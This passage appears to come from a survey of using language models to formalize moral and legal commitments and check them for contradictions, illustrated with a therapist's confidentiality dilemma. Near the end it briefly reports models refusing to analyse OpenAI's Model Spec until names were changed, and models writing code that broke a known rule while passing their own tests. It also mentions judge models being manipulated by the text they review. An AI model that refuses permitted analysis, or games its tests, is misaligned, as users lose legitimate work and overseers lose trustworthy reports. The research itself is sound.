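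Other studies used harder sentences, weaker models or both. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) had three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) translate sentences from three standard reasoning benchmarks and from a new set with seven to ten predicates per sentence. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a system to translate technical requirements into temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" much as deontic logic adds O. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger that translated French tax law into Catala, a programming language built around general rules and exceptions.

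| Study | Model | Task | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tidied premises into first-order logic, 209 samples | One human expert | 99.0% correct |
| Clark and Katz | Three small models | Three standard benchmarks into first-order logic | Z3, against a reference formula | 66.1–73.6% correct |
| Clark and Katz | The same models | Long sentences, 3,000 translations | Z3, against a reference formula | 23.1% correct, 42.9% unreadable |
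| Quansah and Bonnah | Their own system | Over 200,000 requirements into temporal logic | Comparison with a reference formula | 28% equivalent, 86% satisfiable |
| Lorenzo and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | French tax law into Catala | Syntax check | 88.8% readable |

On the long sentences, 2,308 of 3,000 translations were wrong. A parser would have caught the 1,288 that were unreadable, but the other 1,020 would have reached the solver. The temporal-logic result shows a similar gap between satisfiable formulas and those that match the reference. Some mismatches may be acceptable alternative readings, because these comparisons allow only one correct formula per sentence.

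The Catala figure counts only syntax errors, as do the error rates Farjami and colleagues reported for deontic logics, so neither shows how often a model misplaces an O or misstates an exception. Heydari and Leowald argue that a checking program can verify the legal translations. Such a program can find conflicting exceptions and gaps in the rules, but it would miss a wrongly copied tax threshold that caused neither problem.

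Stronger models translate better. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), all the models tested did well, but o3-mini clearly outperformed GPT-4o-mini. The models scored 0.11 to 0.14 higher on textbook sentences than on FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems with more varied wording.

Giving a model the predicate names can also make its translations more accurate. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that Flan-T5-XXL, a model from 2022, was 55% accurate when it had to invent its own predicate names and 70% accurate when given an imperfect list of them. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but they support the earlier advice to settle the key before translating.

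### Why the 99% does not carry over to moral prose

GAAR's expert compared each formula with a premise that the engine had already rewritten. Such a premise, like the final one in the abortion example, makes one claim, states its "if" and "then" explicitly, and has no unexplained pronouns. The model made most of the difficult decisions earlier, when it turned the author's prose into premises, and the 99% does not cover mistakes made at that stage.

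The therapist is more likely to say, "I can't just tell her, he trusted me, though if it came to it I suppose I'd have to." Here "can't" expresses a duty, though the word can also express impossibility. "He trusted me" may be a fact, a reason or both. "If it came to it" presumably means "if she were in serious danger", and "I suppose" could mark doubt about the duty or reluctance to accept it. Someone has to settle these ambiguities to produce a sentence that a model could translate with 99% accuracy.

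Sometimes no single formula is correct. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate reading. "All secrets may not be disclosed" can mean that no secret may be disclosed or only that some may not be. Some words also have unclear limits. Heydari and Leowald discuss H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles. "Serious danger" in C2 is similar, and representing it as g doesn't settle whether a vague threat counts.

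### When "must" does not mean a duty

A translator has to decide whether each sentence states a duty, a permission or a fact. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested how much single words influence how models make this judgment. They used everyday sentences, such as "I play with the boy's cars", and sentences about a role, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" and asked the models whether each sentence was deontic, meaning about obligation. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

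| Model | Everyday, no keyword | Everyday, keyword | Role, no keyword | Role, keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 98 | 6 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 96 | 23 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 86 | 6 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 54 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemma 9B | 1 | 89 | 90 | 100 |
| Qwen 7B | 2 | 88 | 39 | 97 |

People respond to these words too, but less strongly. A hundred participants rated how clearly sentences implied an obligation, on a scale with a maximum of 5. Adding "must" to everyday sentences raised their average rating from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

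The word "bias" may be misleading here. "I ought to play with the boy's cars" does say that something ought to be done, so calling it deontic is defensible. A translator should use O for it whether or not the duty exists, because the formula has to express what the speaker said. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered "yes" to almost none of the everyday sentences, even those with a keyword.

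The risk for a translator lies in sentences where the keyword does not express a duty, and in duties stated without a keyword. The therapist could easily produce both:

| Sentence | What it expresses | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| I have to warn her. | A duty | O w |
| To warn her, I have to disclose what he said. | A bridge premise | □(w → d) |
| She must be in serious danger. | A conclusion about the facts | g |
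| I don't disclose what patients tell me. | A duty, or only a habit | O ¬d, or ¬d |
| I don't have to disclose it. | The absence of a duty | ¬O d |
| I may disclose it. | A permission, or uncertainty about what will happen | ¬O ¬d, or no formula |

A model that relies on keywords could translate the bridge premise as O d, a duty to disclose, although the therapist never accepted that duty. Park and colleagues left out "may" and "can", so their results don't cover permissions. The small model in the PolicyKG study mistranslated some permissions as obligations.

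The average model labelled 88% of the everyday sentences with keywords as obligatory, but only 28% when the prompt gave two positive and two negative examples and told it to explain its reasoning. Keywords also made little difference when Park and colleagues described 110 situations in which someone could not fulfil an obligation and asked models whether it still had to be fulfilled. Keywords seem to matter most when a model classifies a sentence, which is what a translator does. A pipeline can therefore have the model label each sentence as a duty, a permission, a fact or a necessity before it writes a formula, and show the labels to the therapist.

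### Second models and back-translation

Clark and Katz tested several safeguards on pairs of sentences and formulas. Some formulas were correct, and others contained one deliberate error, such as a reversed conditional or an added negation. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct formulas accepted, then the percentage of wrong ones rejected.

| Safeguard | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | Long sentences |
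|---|---|---|---|
| One model as judge (Qwen) | 80.1 / 97.8 | 94.6 / 98.4 | 98.8 / 49.9 |
| Majority of three judges | 99.4 / 61.1 | 97.1 / 64.9 | 99.9 / 26.8 |
| Formula to English and back to a formula | 90.3 / 22.0 | 94.2 / 16.0 | 0.9 / 98.8 |
| Clause-by-clause comparison with the English | 53.0 / 86.3 | 97.7 / 97.6 | 59.1 / 68.4 |

Using a second model to judge translations worked well on the first two benchmarks, but it missed half the errors in long sentences. Adding two more judges and taking a majority vote made the results worse because the new judges accepted almost every translation. A majority vote helps only if the judges can detect errors. All three judges were small models, so a frontier model would probably do better.

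The round trip in the third row has a more basic flaw. It starts from the formula, so it never checks the formula against the original sentence. If a model has written d → w, a careful back-translation gives "if the therapist discloses, the therapist warns her", and translating that sentence produces d → w again, whether or not d → w was a correct translation of the original. On long sentences the round trip failed in the opposite way, since almost no correct formula came back unchanged.

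Back-translation is more useful when someone compares the English version with the original sentence, as the clause-by-clause method does. Even then, the model that writes the English may hide something odd in the formula by making it read naturally. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, back-translation scored 0.578 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the check always ranks a correct formula above a wrong one. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes tracing a failed round trip to the translation step that caused it and repairing only that step.

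Singh and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on formulas that Z3 had labelled equivalent or not equivalent to a reference. It scored 0.961 on their main test but only 0.642 on one unfamiliar dataset. On a set of contested cases, it was better than a judge model at predicting equivalence with the reference (0.907 against 0.654) but worse at predicting how a panel of language models interpreted the sentence (0.679 against 0.778). The panel may make the same mistakes as the judge, since both are language models. For moral commitments, what the speaker meant matters more than equivalence with a reference.

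### Comparing independent translations

A pipeline can also request several translations of a sentence and use a solver to test whether they are equivalent. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system, VERIMED, that treats persistent disagreement among the translations as a sign that the sentence is ambiguous. The solver finds a situation in which the formulas differ, and VERIMED uses it to ask for clarification. If one translation of B1 is w → d and another is w ↔ d ("she gets a warning exactly when the therapist discloses"), they differ when the therapist discloses without warning her, so the pipeline can ask the therapist whether that is possible.

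*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for procedural manuals. One model-written formalization describes the procedure, another lists checks on an agent's actions, and a solver looks for sequences of actions that only one of them allows. The method treats neither version as the correct one, and a person steps in if automatic repair fails.

Agreement among samples from the same model is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it seems, because the samples tend to share the model's misreadings. A vote among five samples scored 0.863 in Singh and colleagues' test, well above back-translation but below the trained model. Heydari and Leowald cite a system outside law that reached 99% soundness by cross-checking redundant formalizations. Soundness concerns only the answers a system approves, so this does not mean the system translated 99% of sentences correctly.

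The translations are more independent if one of them doesn't come from a language model. Clark and Katz's tool derives the possible readings of a sentence from a hand-built English grammar and accepts a formula only if it is equivalent to one of those readings. It made no mistakes on the deliberately altered formulas, but it left 22% of ProofWriter's correct reference formulas undecided, and it needs rules tailored to each domain. It can also accept a reading that the grammar allows but few speakers would intend, such as taking "some A is not P" to mean that no A is P. Its target logic has no obligation operator O, so it could not check the therapist's duties without an extension.

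Finding a translation error is easier than fixing it. When Clark and Katz told the models to try again on 500 rejected translations, only 4.8% passed within three attempts. Adding a short diagnosis raised this to 22.8%. Showing the models the acceptable formulas raised it to 62.6%, but using those formulas is closer to copying than to repair.

### Test inferences and human review

Test inferences, which an earlier section used to choose between formulas, can also catch translation errors. Three tests are enough to expose six plausible mistranslations of B1:

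- From B1 and "the therapist warns her", it should follow that the therapist discloses.
- From B1 and "the therapist discloses", it should not follow that the therapist warns her.
- From B1 alone, it should not follow that the therapist discloses.

| Wrong formula | Warns, so discloses | Discloses, so warns | Discloses, from B1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| d → w | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| w → ¬d | Caught | Missed | Missed |
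| ¬w → d | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| w ↔ d | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| w ∧ d | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| d | Missed | Missed | Caught |

No single test catches more than three of the six errors. All three tests also accept w → d, which is too weak because it lacks the □. Catching this error requires a fourth test, which checks that "the therapist does not warn her" does not imply "warning her requires disclosure". If the model that wrote the formula also writes the tests, it may build the same misreading into both, so the expected answers should come from a person.

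The therapist is also the only one who knows what they meant. None of these studies measured how many errors people catch by reading formulas, and GAAR's 99% rests on one expert's judgment. Reference translations that look expert can also be wrong. The study of Flan-T5-XXL found errors in MALLS, one of its training datasets.

People without training in logic need the formulas in English, but a simple program can translate them without a language model. Using the key and a fixed phrase for each symbol, it can turn a formula into "if the therapist warns her, the therapist discloses." The result is clumsy, but it shows errors such as a reversed conditional or a missing "ought", which a fluent paraphrase might hide. The therapist can then compare this version with the original sentence and answer a few questions about specific situations.

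## False contradictions and missed contradictions

A mistranslated formula does harm only if it changes what the solver reports, which it can do in two ways. A *false contradiction* appears in the formulas but not in the commitments, and it may lead the therapist to give up a sound principle. A *missed contradiction* is a real conflict between commitments that doesn't appear in the formulas, so the therapist goes on believing that the commitments are consistent.

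### Which way an error pushes the verdict

If a wrong formula is stronger than the right one, meaning that it entails the right one, it can create a false contradiction but can't hide a real one. Every situation that makes the stronger formula true also makes the right one true, so the error can only rule out situations in which the whole list of commitments is true. A weaker formula can only add such situations, so the only possible error is a missed contradiction.

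This rule sorts most of the errors in the classification from *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which is based partly on a 2008 study of 604,000 faulty translations by students. The effects in the last column follow from the rule.

| Error | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | P ∧ Q for P → Q | False contradiction |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃x P(x) for ∀x P(x) | Missed contradiction |
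| Wrong direction | Q → P for P → Q | Either |
| Wrong negation | P for ¬P | Either |
| Fabrication | A formula for a claim that the text doesn't make | False contradiction |
| Omission | No formula for a claim that the text does make | Missed contradiction |

A reversed conditional is neither stronger nor weaker than the original, so it can hide a contradiction or create one, depending on the rest of the list. In an earlier section, writing B1 backwards, as d → w, hid the conflict between C1 and C2. Suppose another therapist thinks they ought to tell the police what the patient said (O d) and ought not to contact the woman (O ¬w), because that might provoke him. These duties are consistent with □(w → d), but the reversed □(d → w) makes them contradictory in standard deontic logic (SDL).

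Similarly, a key that uses one letter for two ideas can create a false contradiction but can't hide a real one, and the reverse is true of a key that uses two letters for one idea. To see why, suppose a list has a model after we replace two letters with one. Giving both original letters the value of their replacement then yields a model of the original list.

All of this holds only in logics where adding a formula never cancels a consequence. In an answer set program, adding a rule can cancel one, so leaving a rule out can create a contradiction. Deleting the exception for danger from the therapist's program, for example, left it without an answer set.

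### Errors that create a contradiction

Each row of the table contains two remarks that fit together easily and formulas for them that are contradictory in SDL.

| Error | What the therapist says | Wrong formulas | Better formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol for two ideas | I ought to tell her that she is in danger. I ought not to tell her what he said. | O t, O ¬t | O a, O ¬d |
| A rule of thumb without its exceptions | One ought to keep confidences. He asked me to tell his doctor, so I ought to. | s → O ¬d, s, O d | (s ∧ ¬c) → O ¬d, s, c, O d |
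| A permission written as a duty | I may talk to my supervisor about this, and I may leave it. | O u, O ¬u | ¬O ¬u, ¬O u |
| An overgeneral premise | I ought not to harm a patient. I ought to tell the ambulance crew what he swallowed. | O ¬h, O q, □(q → h) | O ¬h, O q |

In the first row, t stands for "the therapist tells her", which covers both the warning (a) and the disclosure (d). Using one letter for both has the same effect as adding □(a ↔ d), which contains B1 and its converse. If B1 is true, the verdict "contradictory" happens to be right, but no formula on the list states B1, so the therapist has no chance to question it. A written key would expose the double meaning, but according to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), most work on such translation requires only the formula and leaves readers to infer from context what its symbols mean.

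In the second row, c stands for "the patient agrees to the disclosure". The therapist would add this exception at once if someone mentioned it. The small model in the PolicyKG study sometimes made the mistake in the third row.

In the last row, the language model has added the premise that every disclosure harms the patient, which yields □(q → h). *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) gives "all animals are mammals" as an example of this kind of overgeneralization, and has the model check each quantifier against its world knowledge. That check works for factual claims about harm but not for "one ought never to lie", because the therapist decides how widely that principle applies.

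A translation can also create a false contradiction by dropping a hedge. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes a checklist for judging translations, and one item covers formulas that present as actual what the sentence presents as merely possible. "Warning her might give away what he said" means ◇(w ∧ d), which is consistent with C1 and C2. If the model ignores "might" and writes □(w → d), the therapist gets a false dilemma.

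### Errors that hide a contradiction

Speakers vary their words, and a model may treat each new word as a new idea. Suppose the therapist says, "I ought not to disclose what he said. I ought to warn her. I can't warn her without revealing what he said." With r for "the therapist reveals what he said", the formulas are:

- O ¬d
- O w
- □(w → r)

A solver finds these consistent. They are all true if, in the only ideal world, the therapist warns her, reveals everything the patient said and discloses none of it. Nobody could do that, but no formula connects d with r. Adding □(r → d) restores the contradiction. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a model writes the predicate "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, and the solver treats them as unrelated.

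A pipeline can use the solver to look for split symbols. It merges two letters, runs the check again, and asks the therapist about that pair if the verdict changes. Here merging d with r produces a contradiction, and so does merging d with w. The therapist would then answer two questions:

- Could you reveal what he said without disclosing it?
- Could you warn her without disclosing what he said?

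The second question would also recover B1 if the therapist had never mentioned it, so the same test finds omitted bridge premises. But it can produce many questions. A list that requires ten acts and forbids ten others has a hundred pairs whose merger is contradictory, and most of the questions would be as pointless as "Could you warn her without lying?"

Weakening a "must" is less dangerous than it looks. The table shows what happens in SDL when a model mistranslates C1 or C2 but translates B1 correctly as □(w → d).

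| C1 becomes | C2 becomes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| O ¬d (must not disclose) | O w (must warn) | Contradictory |
| O ¬d | ¬O ¬w (may warn) | Contradictory |
| ¬O d (need not disclose) | O w | Contradictory |
| ¬O d | ¬O ¬w | Consistent |
| O ¬d | ◇w (is able to warn) | Consistent |

The second row is contradictory because permission to warn her requires an ideal world in which the therapist warns her. By B1, the therapist also discloses in that world, which O ¬d rules out. The conflict therefore remains visible when only one duty is softened to a permission. It disappears when both duties become permissions, when the model turns a duty into a mere ability, or, as an earlier section showed, when the model weakens B1 to w → d.

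### Auditing a reported rate of contradiction

Some researchers have used this kind of translation to measure how often language models contradict themselves. For *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum wrote four moral scenarios. In one, a person tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her husband is at the grocery store, although he died five years ago. The others concern funding for libraries, funding for a hospital and the firing of a remorseful employee.

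For each scenario, Nokhiz and colleagues wrote three prompts reflecting deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), three reflecting utilitarianism (which judges them by outcomes) and three reflecting virtue ethics (which looks at character). They gave these 36 prompts to three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). Gemini agents and human annotators translated each answer into formulas of modal logic. The team then compared two answers only if they came from the same model and shared a scenario and ethical school.

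The headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from seven of nine pairs, all about the mother and all under the deontological prompts. Across all scenarios, 9 of 36 pairs conflict for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics, or 19 of 108 (18%) overall. The paper reports averages of 0.22 for utilitarianism and 0.1375 for virtue ethics, but its own entries give 0.19 and 0.08.

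The paper's worked example for deontology uses two of Llama's answers. According to one, the moral correctness of the choice depends on "the motivations and consequences". According to the other, it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on considering the long-term consequences. With M for "the choice is morally correct", the translations are:

- M ↔ B, where B means that motivations and consequences form the basis of the decision.
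- M ↔ O(W ∧ E), where W means that the person weighs honesty against protecting her, and E that they consider the long-term consequences.

Together these yield B ↔ O(W ∧ E). Nokhiz and colleagues object that this equates a description with an obligation, and they count the pair as a conflict. But ↔ requires only that both sides have the same truth value. If M, B, W and E are all true in a single world that is ideal from its own standpoint, both formulas are true. All eleven formulas printed for the two answers are true in such a world if the person tells the lie and not the truth, the lie is not a straightforward violation of duty, and every other letter is true. The formulas are therefore consistent, contrary to the analysts' reading.

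The translation also wrongly treats "depends on" as "if and only if", and it uses M for two different choices. One prompt asks whether it is right to lie to the mother, and the other asks whether it is right to tell her the truth. If each choice had its own letter, not even the equivalence would follow.

The other six conflicts behind the 78% are no firmer.

| Model and number of pairs | Stated conflict | Why the formulas are consistent |
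|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, two | Kantian or strict deontological ethics forbids any lie, or permits one to a person with diminished autonomy | Both claims concern what follows if that ethic applies, and no formula states that it does |
| Llama, three (including the worked example) | Different accounts of what moral correctness depends on | The two sides of each ↔ can have the same truth value |
| Mistral, one | Respecting the mother's right to the truth is a duty, or telling her the truth is only possibly one | An actual duty is also a possible one |
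| Mistral, one | A universal duty forbids deceiving her, or morality depends on individual values | The formulas have no letter in common |

Each of the seven pairs also has a model when every formula for both answers is included, not just those that Nokhiz and colleagues cite, so a solver would have reported no contradictions for this scenario. GPT-OSS's account of Kant can fairly be criticized because its answers differ about what Kant's ethics implies. But their verdicts on the case are much the same, since two answers defend the lie and the other calls rigid truth-telling morally questionable.

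GPT-OSS also uses the same symbol to mean that the mother is protected from unnecessary distress in one answer's key and that her distress gets worse in another's. None of the stated conflicts uses that symbol. But if someone gave both answers to a solver without renaming it, the formula for "beneficence requires protecting her from distress" would also mean that beneficence requires making her distress worse.

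### The library example needs a bridge

In the utilitarian example, one of Llama's answers describes sending money to small rural branches as "morally justifiable" and "morally correct". According to another, funding the busy branches "could be considered morally justifiable" from a utilitarian perspective. Nokhiz and colleagues translate the first answer as O f, a duty to fund the small branches (f), and argue that funding the busy ones (b) must then be impermissible.

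That step requires a bridge premise, □¬(f ∧ b), which is not among their formulas. The premise is reasonable, because the scenario presents the two policies as alternatives. With it, O f contradicts a permission for b. But "morally justifiable" expresses a permission, and "morally correct" needn't mean that every other choice is wrong. If we write both answers as permissions, ¬O ¬f and ¬O ¬b, they are consistent even with the bridge premise, since f can hold in one ideal world and b in another. The reported contradiction therefore comes from omitting the bridge premise and writing a permission as a duty. The answer about the busy branches also ends by favouring a more equitable approach that serves every community, so the two answers lean in the same direction.

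Some of the virtue-ethics conflicts arise because one answer is worded more strongly than another. One of Llama's answers is that funding the hospital's wing for dying children involves a utilitarian trade-off, and another is that it may perpetuate one. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a clash, although the two answers are compatible, because something that is certain is also possible.

### What the rates measure

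Other conflicts in the paper look real from the answers themselves. Under the utilitarian prompts, Llama calls it "questionable" to put the dying children ahead of the adults a screening clinic would save, but elsewhere calls it "morally correct". GPT-OSS writes that letting the remorseful employee stay "can be morally correct" with safeguards, but in another answer writes that the sound choice is to fire the employee.

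The method can also miss a change of view. GPT-OSS gave three answers about the mother under the utilitarian prompts. One treats the lie as permissible in some circumstances, and the other two reject it. Nokhiz and colleagues report a conflict between the permissive answer and only one of the rejections. That rejection uses the same letter as the permissive answer for balancing the moral principles, and has a □ in front of its verdict on the lie. They don't count the other rejection, which uses a different letter for the balancing and has no □.

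The rates therefore measure how often the analysts judged that two translated answers did not fit together. They are not rates of logical contradiction, because they include differences of strength, definition and emphasis. They may also overstate or understate how often the models' positions changed. The 78% rests on only nine answers, three from each model.

A changed answer would not always be a fault either, because the three prompts for a scenario contain different arguments and some ask about opposite acts. A reasonable person might also answer them differently. The study had only one answer per model and prompt, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their translation may lose nuance when an answer is hedged or ambiguous.

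### How many alarms are real

A therapist who receives the verdict "contradictory" needs to know how likely it is to be correct. The following figures are illustrative assumptions, and the error rates in the previous section show how widely the real ones vary.

If a model mistranslates 5% of formulas, and the errors are independent, a list of 20 formulas is entirely correct with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Most errors don't change the verdict on whether a list is consistent, so estimating how often the verdicts are right takes separate assumptions. Suppose 10% of lists are inconsistent, and the pipeline flags 80% of those and 5% of the consistent ones. Of 1,000 lists, it would flag 80 of the 100 inconsistent lists and 45 of the 900 consistent ones, so 64% of its flags would be correct.

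The result depends heavily on how common real contradictions are. The table keeps the 80% and the 5% fixed.

| Lists that are truly inconsistent | Alarms that are real | "Consistent" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

The last column can be falsely reassuring. In the middle row, 97.7% of "consistent" verdicts are right, but 90% of the lists were consistent to begin with.

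False alarms are easy to find if the pipeline reports a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS), the small set of formulas that produces the contradiction. The mistake behind a false contradiction is always in the MUS, because if every formula there matched its sentence and every letter kept a single meaning, the sentences themselves would contradict each other. The therapist only has to reread those sentences and the key entries for their letters. With three formulas in each MUS, checking all 125 alarms means rereading 375 formulas.

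A verdict of "consistent" gives the therapist nothing comparable to reread. The 20 missed contradictions are among 875 lists containing 17,500 formulas in total, and if the cause is an omitted bridge, there is no faulty formula to find. Printing the solver's model in English sometimes helps. A therapist who reads "you reveal what he said, and you do not disclose it" will notice the split symbol at once. But if B1 is missing, the model describes a therapist who warns the woman and keeps the secret, which does not look like an error.

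## Checking the text without formalizing it

Most of the errors described in the last two sections happen during translation. One way to avoid them is to leave the therapist's principles in English, give them to a language model and ask whether any of them conflict.

The argument for this method is that translation loses the details that decide whether a conflict is real. "You should tell a supervisor" is weaker than "you must tell a supervisor", but standard deontic logic (SDL) has only one obligation operator, O, for both. An exception on another page can remove a conflict between two rules, and a pipeline that formalizes one sentence at a time may never connect the exception to those rules.

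Some conflicts are not logical contradictions. *Privacy Washing* (2026) looks for privacy policies in which a broad reassurance conflicts with a specific practice described elsewhere, and notes that symbolic methods aren't designed to detect this. A therapist's leaflet might similarly promise that "your privacy comes first" and also mention a weekly meeting where colleagues discuss patients. Accurate translations of these two statements into logic could easily be consistent, but a patient would still have good reason to complain.

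### An audit of OpenAI's Model Spec

The most developed example of the method concerns the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI sets out how its language models should behave. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, present a system called VeriSpec, which works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the document into rules, still in English. Each rule has a condition, a required behaviour, an authority level and the surrounding passages that help to interpret it. The August 2026 version yielded 405 rules.
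2. The system groups rules on related topics. Comparing every pair would take over 80,000 checks, so it forms 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. All the rules in a group have the same authority level, because the Model Spec already settles conflicts between levels.
3. Claude Opus 5 reads each group five times and looks for conflicts. To report one, it has to describe a concrete situation (a *witness*), explain why both rules apply and no response could satisfy them, and show that the surrounding passages don't resolve the problem.

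In one confirmed conflict, a user pastes in code with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and return only the code. One rule requires the model to leave the rest of the text unchanged, while another requires code meant for use to run without syntax errors.

The definition of inconsistency behind step 3 comes from logic. Let P₁ and P₂ be the conditions of two rules with the same authority, and Q₁ and Q₂ the behaviour they require. Leaving out the surrounding passages, the rules are inconsistent when:

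∃s (P₁(s) ∧ P₂(s) ∧ UNSAT(Q₁(s), Q₂(s)))

In words, there is a possible situation s in which both rules apply and nobody could do what both require. C1 and C2 meet this definition. The witness is a situation in which a patient makes a confidential threat against a woman who will ignore any warning that doesn't reveal what he said, and it supplies the bridge premise B1. One possible conflict is enough, so the definition is much stricter than Marcus's and closer to what McConnell called harmony.

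A solver normally computes UNSAT, but here it is the language model's opinion that no response would satisfy both rules, and a person then has to check that opinion. The definition also covers only pairs of rules, so it would miss the earlier case of the therapist with two patients to see, where the three duties conflict only when taken together.

### What the audit found

The 160 readings produced 17 reports, covering 13 distinct candidate conflicts. Two reviewers confirmed five of the 13 (38.5%). The model calls cost $55.62, or $11.12 per confirmed conflict, not counting the reviewers' time. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began discussing the five cases internally.

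Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods, all using Claude Opus 5 and five attempts.

| Method | Reported | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with the whole document | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Single prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| Original text by section, witness needed | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Extracted rules by section, witness needed | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
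| VeriSpec's groups, no witness needed | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

Requiring a witness made a large difference. Without it, the reviewers had to read 221 reports to find three real conflicts. Most of the false reports arose because the model overlooked exceptions or responses that would satisfy both rules. Anyone checking their own principles with a chatbot should therefore ask for a specific situation in which the principles clash.

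The results show that VeriSpec is better than other ways of prompting a language model. But none of the five alternatives used formalization, so the results don't test the claim that translating the Model Spec would have lost too much meaning.

One of the confirmed cases suggests that a formula can preserve a distinction that the English method blurs. A parent describes conduct that put their child at risk and then asks, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One rule permits the model to be polite to avoid worsening worries about self-image, and another forbids flattery. These rules are consistent by VeriSpec's definition, because a response without flattery obeys both, and not using a permission doesn't violate it. In SDL, however, if r stands for "the model gives the reassurance", the permission is ¬O ¬r and the prohibition is O ¬r, which contradict each other. So the reviewers may have been right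 that the document is defective, but deontic logic explains the defect better than VeriSpec's definition does. Writing the formulas would also have raised the possibility that the permission is an exception to the ban on flattery.

Nobody can say how many conflicts VeriSpec missed, because there is no complete list to compare with. Xie and colleagues report that the number of distinct candidates levelled off at the fifth attempt, but that was the last attempt. The 17 reports covered 13 candidates, so at least nine came up only once, and a sixth attempt might well have found more.

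### Asking for an answer and asking for a check

The wording of a request affects whether a language model mentions a conflict. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) made 108 defective cases by planting contradictions in 91 short cases about US income tax. In one, Alice and Bob file their taxes separately, but an added sentence says they file jointly. Six models had to calculate the tax or return "null" if the facts didn't determine an answer.

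The four models that were accurate on the original cases mostly ignored the contradictions. They gave the original case's answer 63–76% of the time and declined to answer at most 15% of the time. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini calculated Alice's tax as $6,621 when asked for the amount, but correctly identified the conflict when asked to check the facts. None of the six models wrongly reported a contradiction in more than 5.5% of the original cases.

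Repeating the tax calculation was a poor substitute for asking about consistency. Disagreement among three attempts revealed only 11–35% of the contradictions, although some models ran at a setting that reduces variation between attempts.

A therapist who asks "What should I do about this patient?" may likewise get confident advice that leaves out one of their principles without notice, so it helps to ask separately whether the principles conflict. But the tax contradictions were easier than the therapist's. "They file jointly" and "they file separately" contradict each other without any further premise, and the four accurate models caught 95–97% of such cases. They caught only 30–59% of the cases that combined a child with a statement that there were no dependents. Those claims conflict only if the child meets legal tests of age and support, much as C1 and C2 conflict only given B1. Sadowski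 and Chudziak note that some of these "misses" may therefore be correct. They also warn that a model checking its own input can make the same mistakes in both tasks, and they suggest adding solver-based checks, which take more work.

A model may also notice a conflict and fail to act on it. In an example from *FCP* (2026), three models received a request for a checkout program with conflicting rules. All three identified the conflict, but each wrote a program that violated one of the rules and passed the model's own tests.

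### The case for the solver

The table compares the two methods on the same features.

| | Solver with formulas | Language model with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the check | The same formulas get the same verdict | The verdict can change |
| Evidence for a conflict | A proof that a program can check | A situation and an argument that a person has to judge |
| Evidence for consistency | A model in which all the formulas are true | Usually only the absence of a report |
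| Exceptions and context | Only what the formulas include | Everything in the text, if the model takes it into account |
| What a reader can dispute | A particular formula | Any step of an informal argument |

The solver's advantages apply only after the text has been translated into formulas. Two translations of the same list can get different verdicts, and according to *FCP*, a proved property that misstates the requirement gives false assurance about every behaviour it covers. But the therapist can read "if the therapist discloses, the therapist warns her", say this isn't what they meant, and have the solver run again with everything else unchanged. Objecting to a language model's verdict doesn't isolate the mistake in this way, and a second run may change other parts of the answer too. *FCP* also notes that the text under review can manipulate a model acting as judge, and that such judges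 favour their own output.

Language models can also refuse the task. Xie and colleagues had to replace the names of OpenAI and its models before proprietary models would analyse the Model Spec in depth, and Claude Fable 5.1 still blocked most requests. Models could similarly refuse to check a list of commitments about a patient who plans an attack.

A model with access to the whole text can still miss contradictions in it. *Policy Central* (2026), a study of conflicts in police policy, cites evidence that GPT-4 was unreliable on contradictions that depend on context, and that current models fail to detect conflicts between clinical guidelines.

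Direct comparisons come from other fields and point in different directions:

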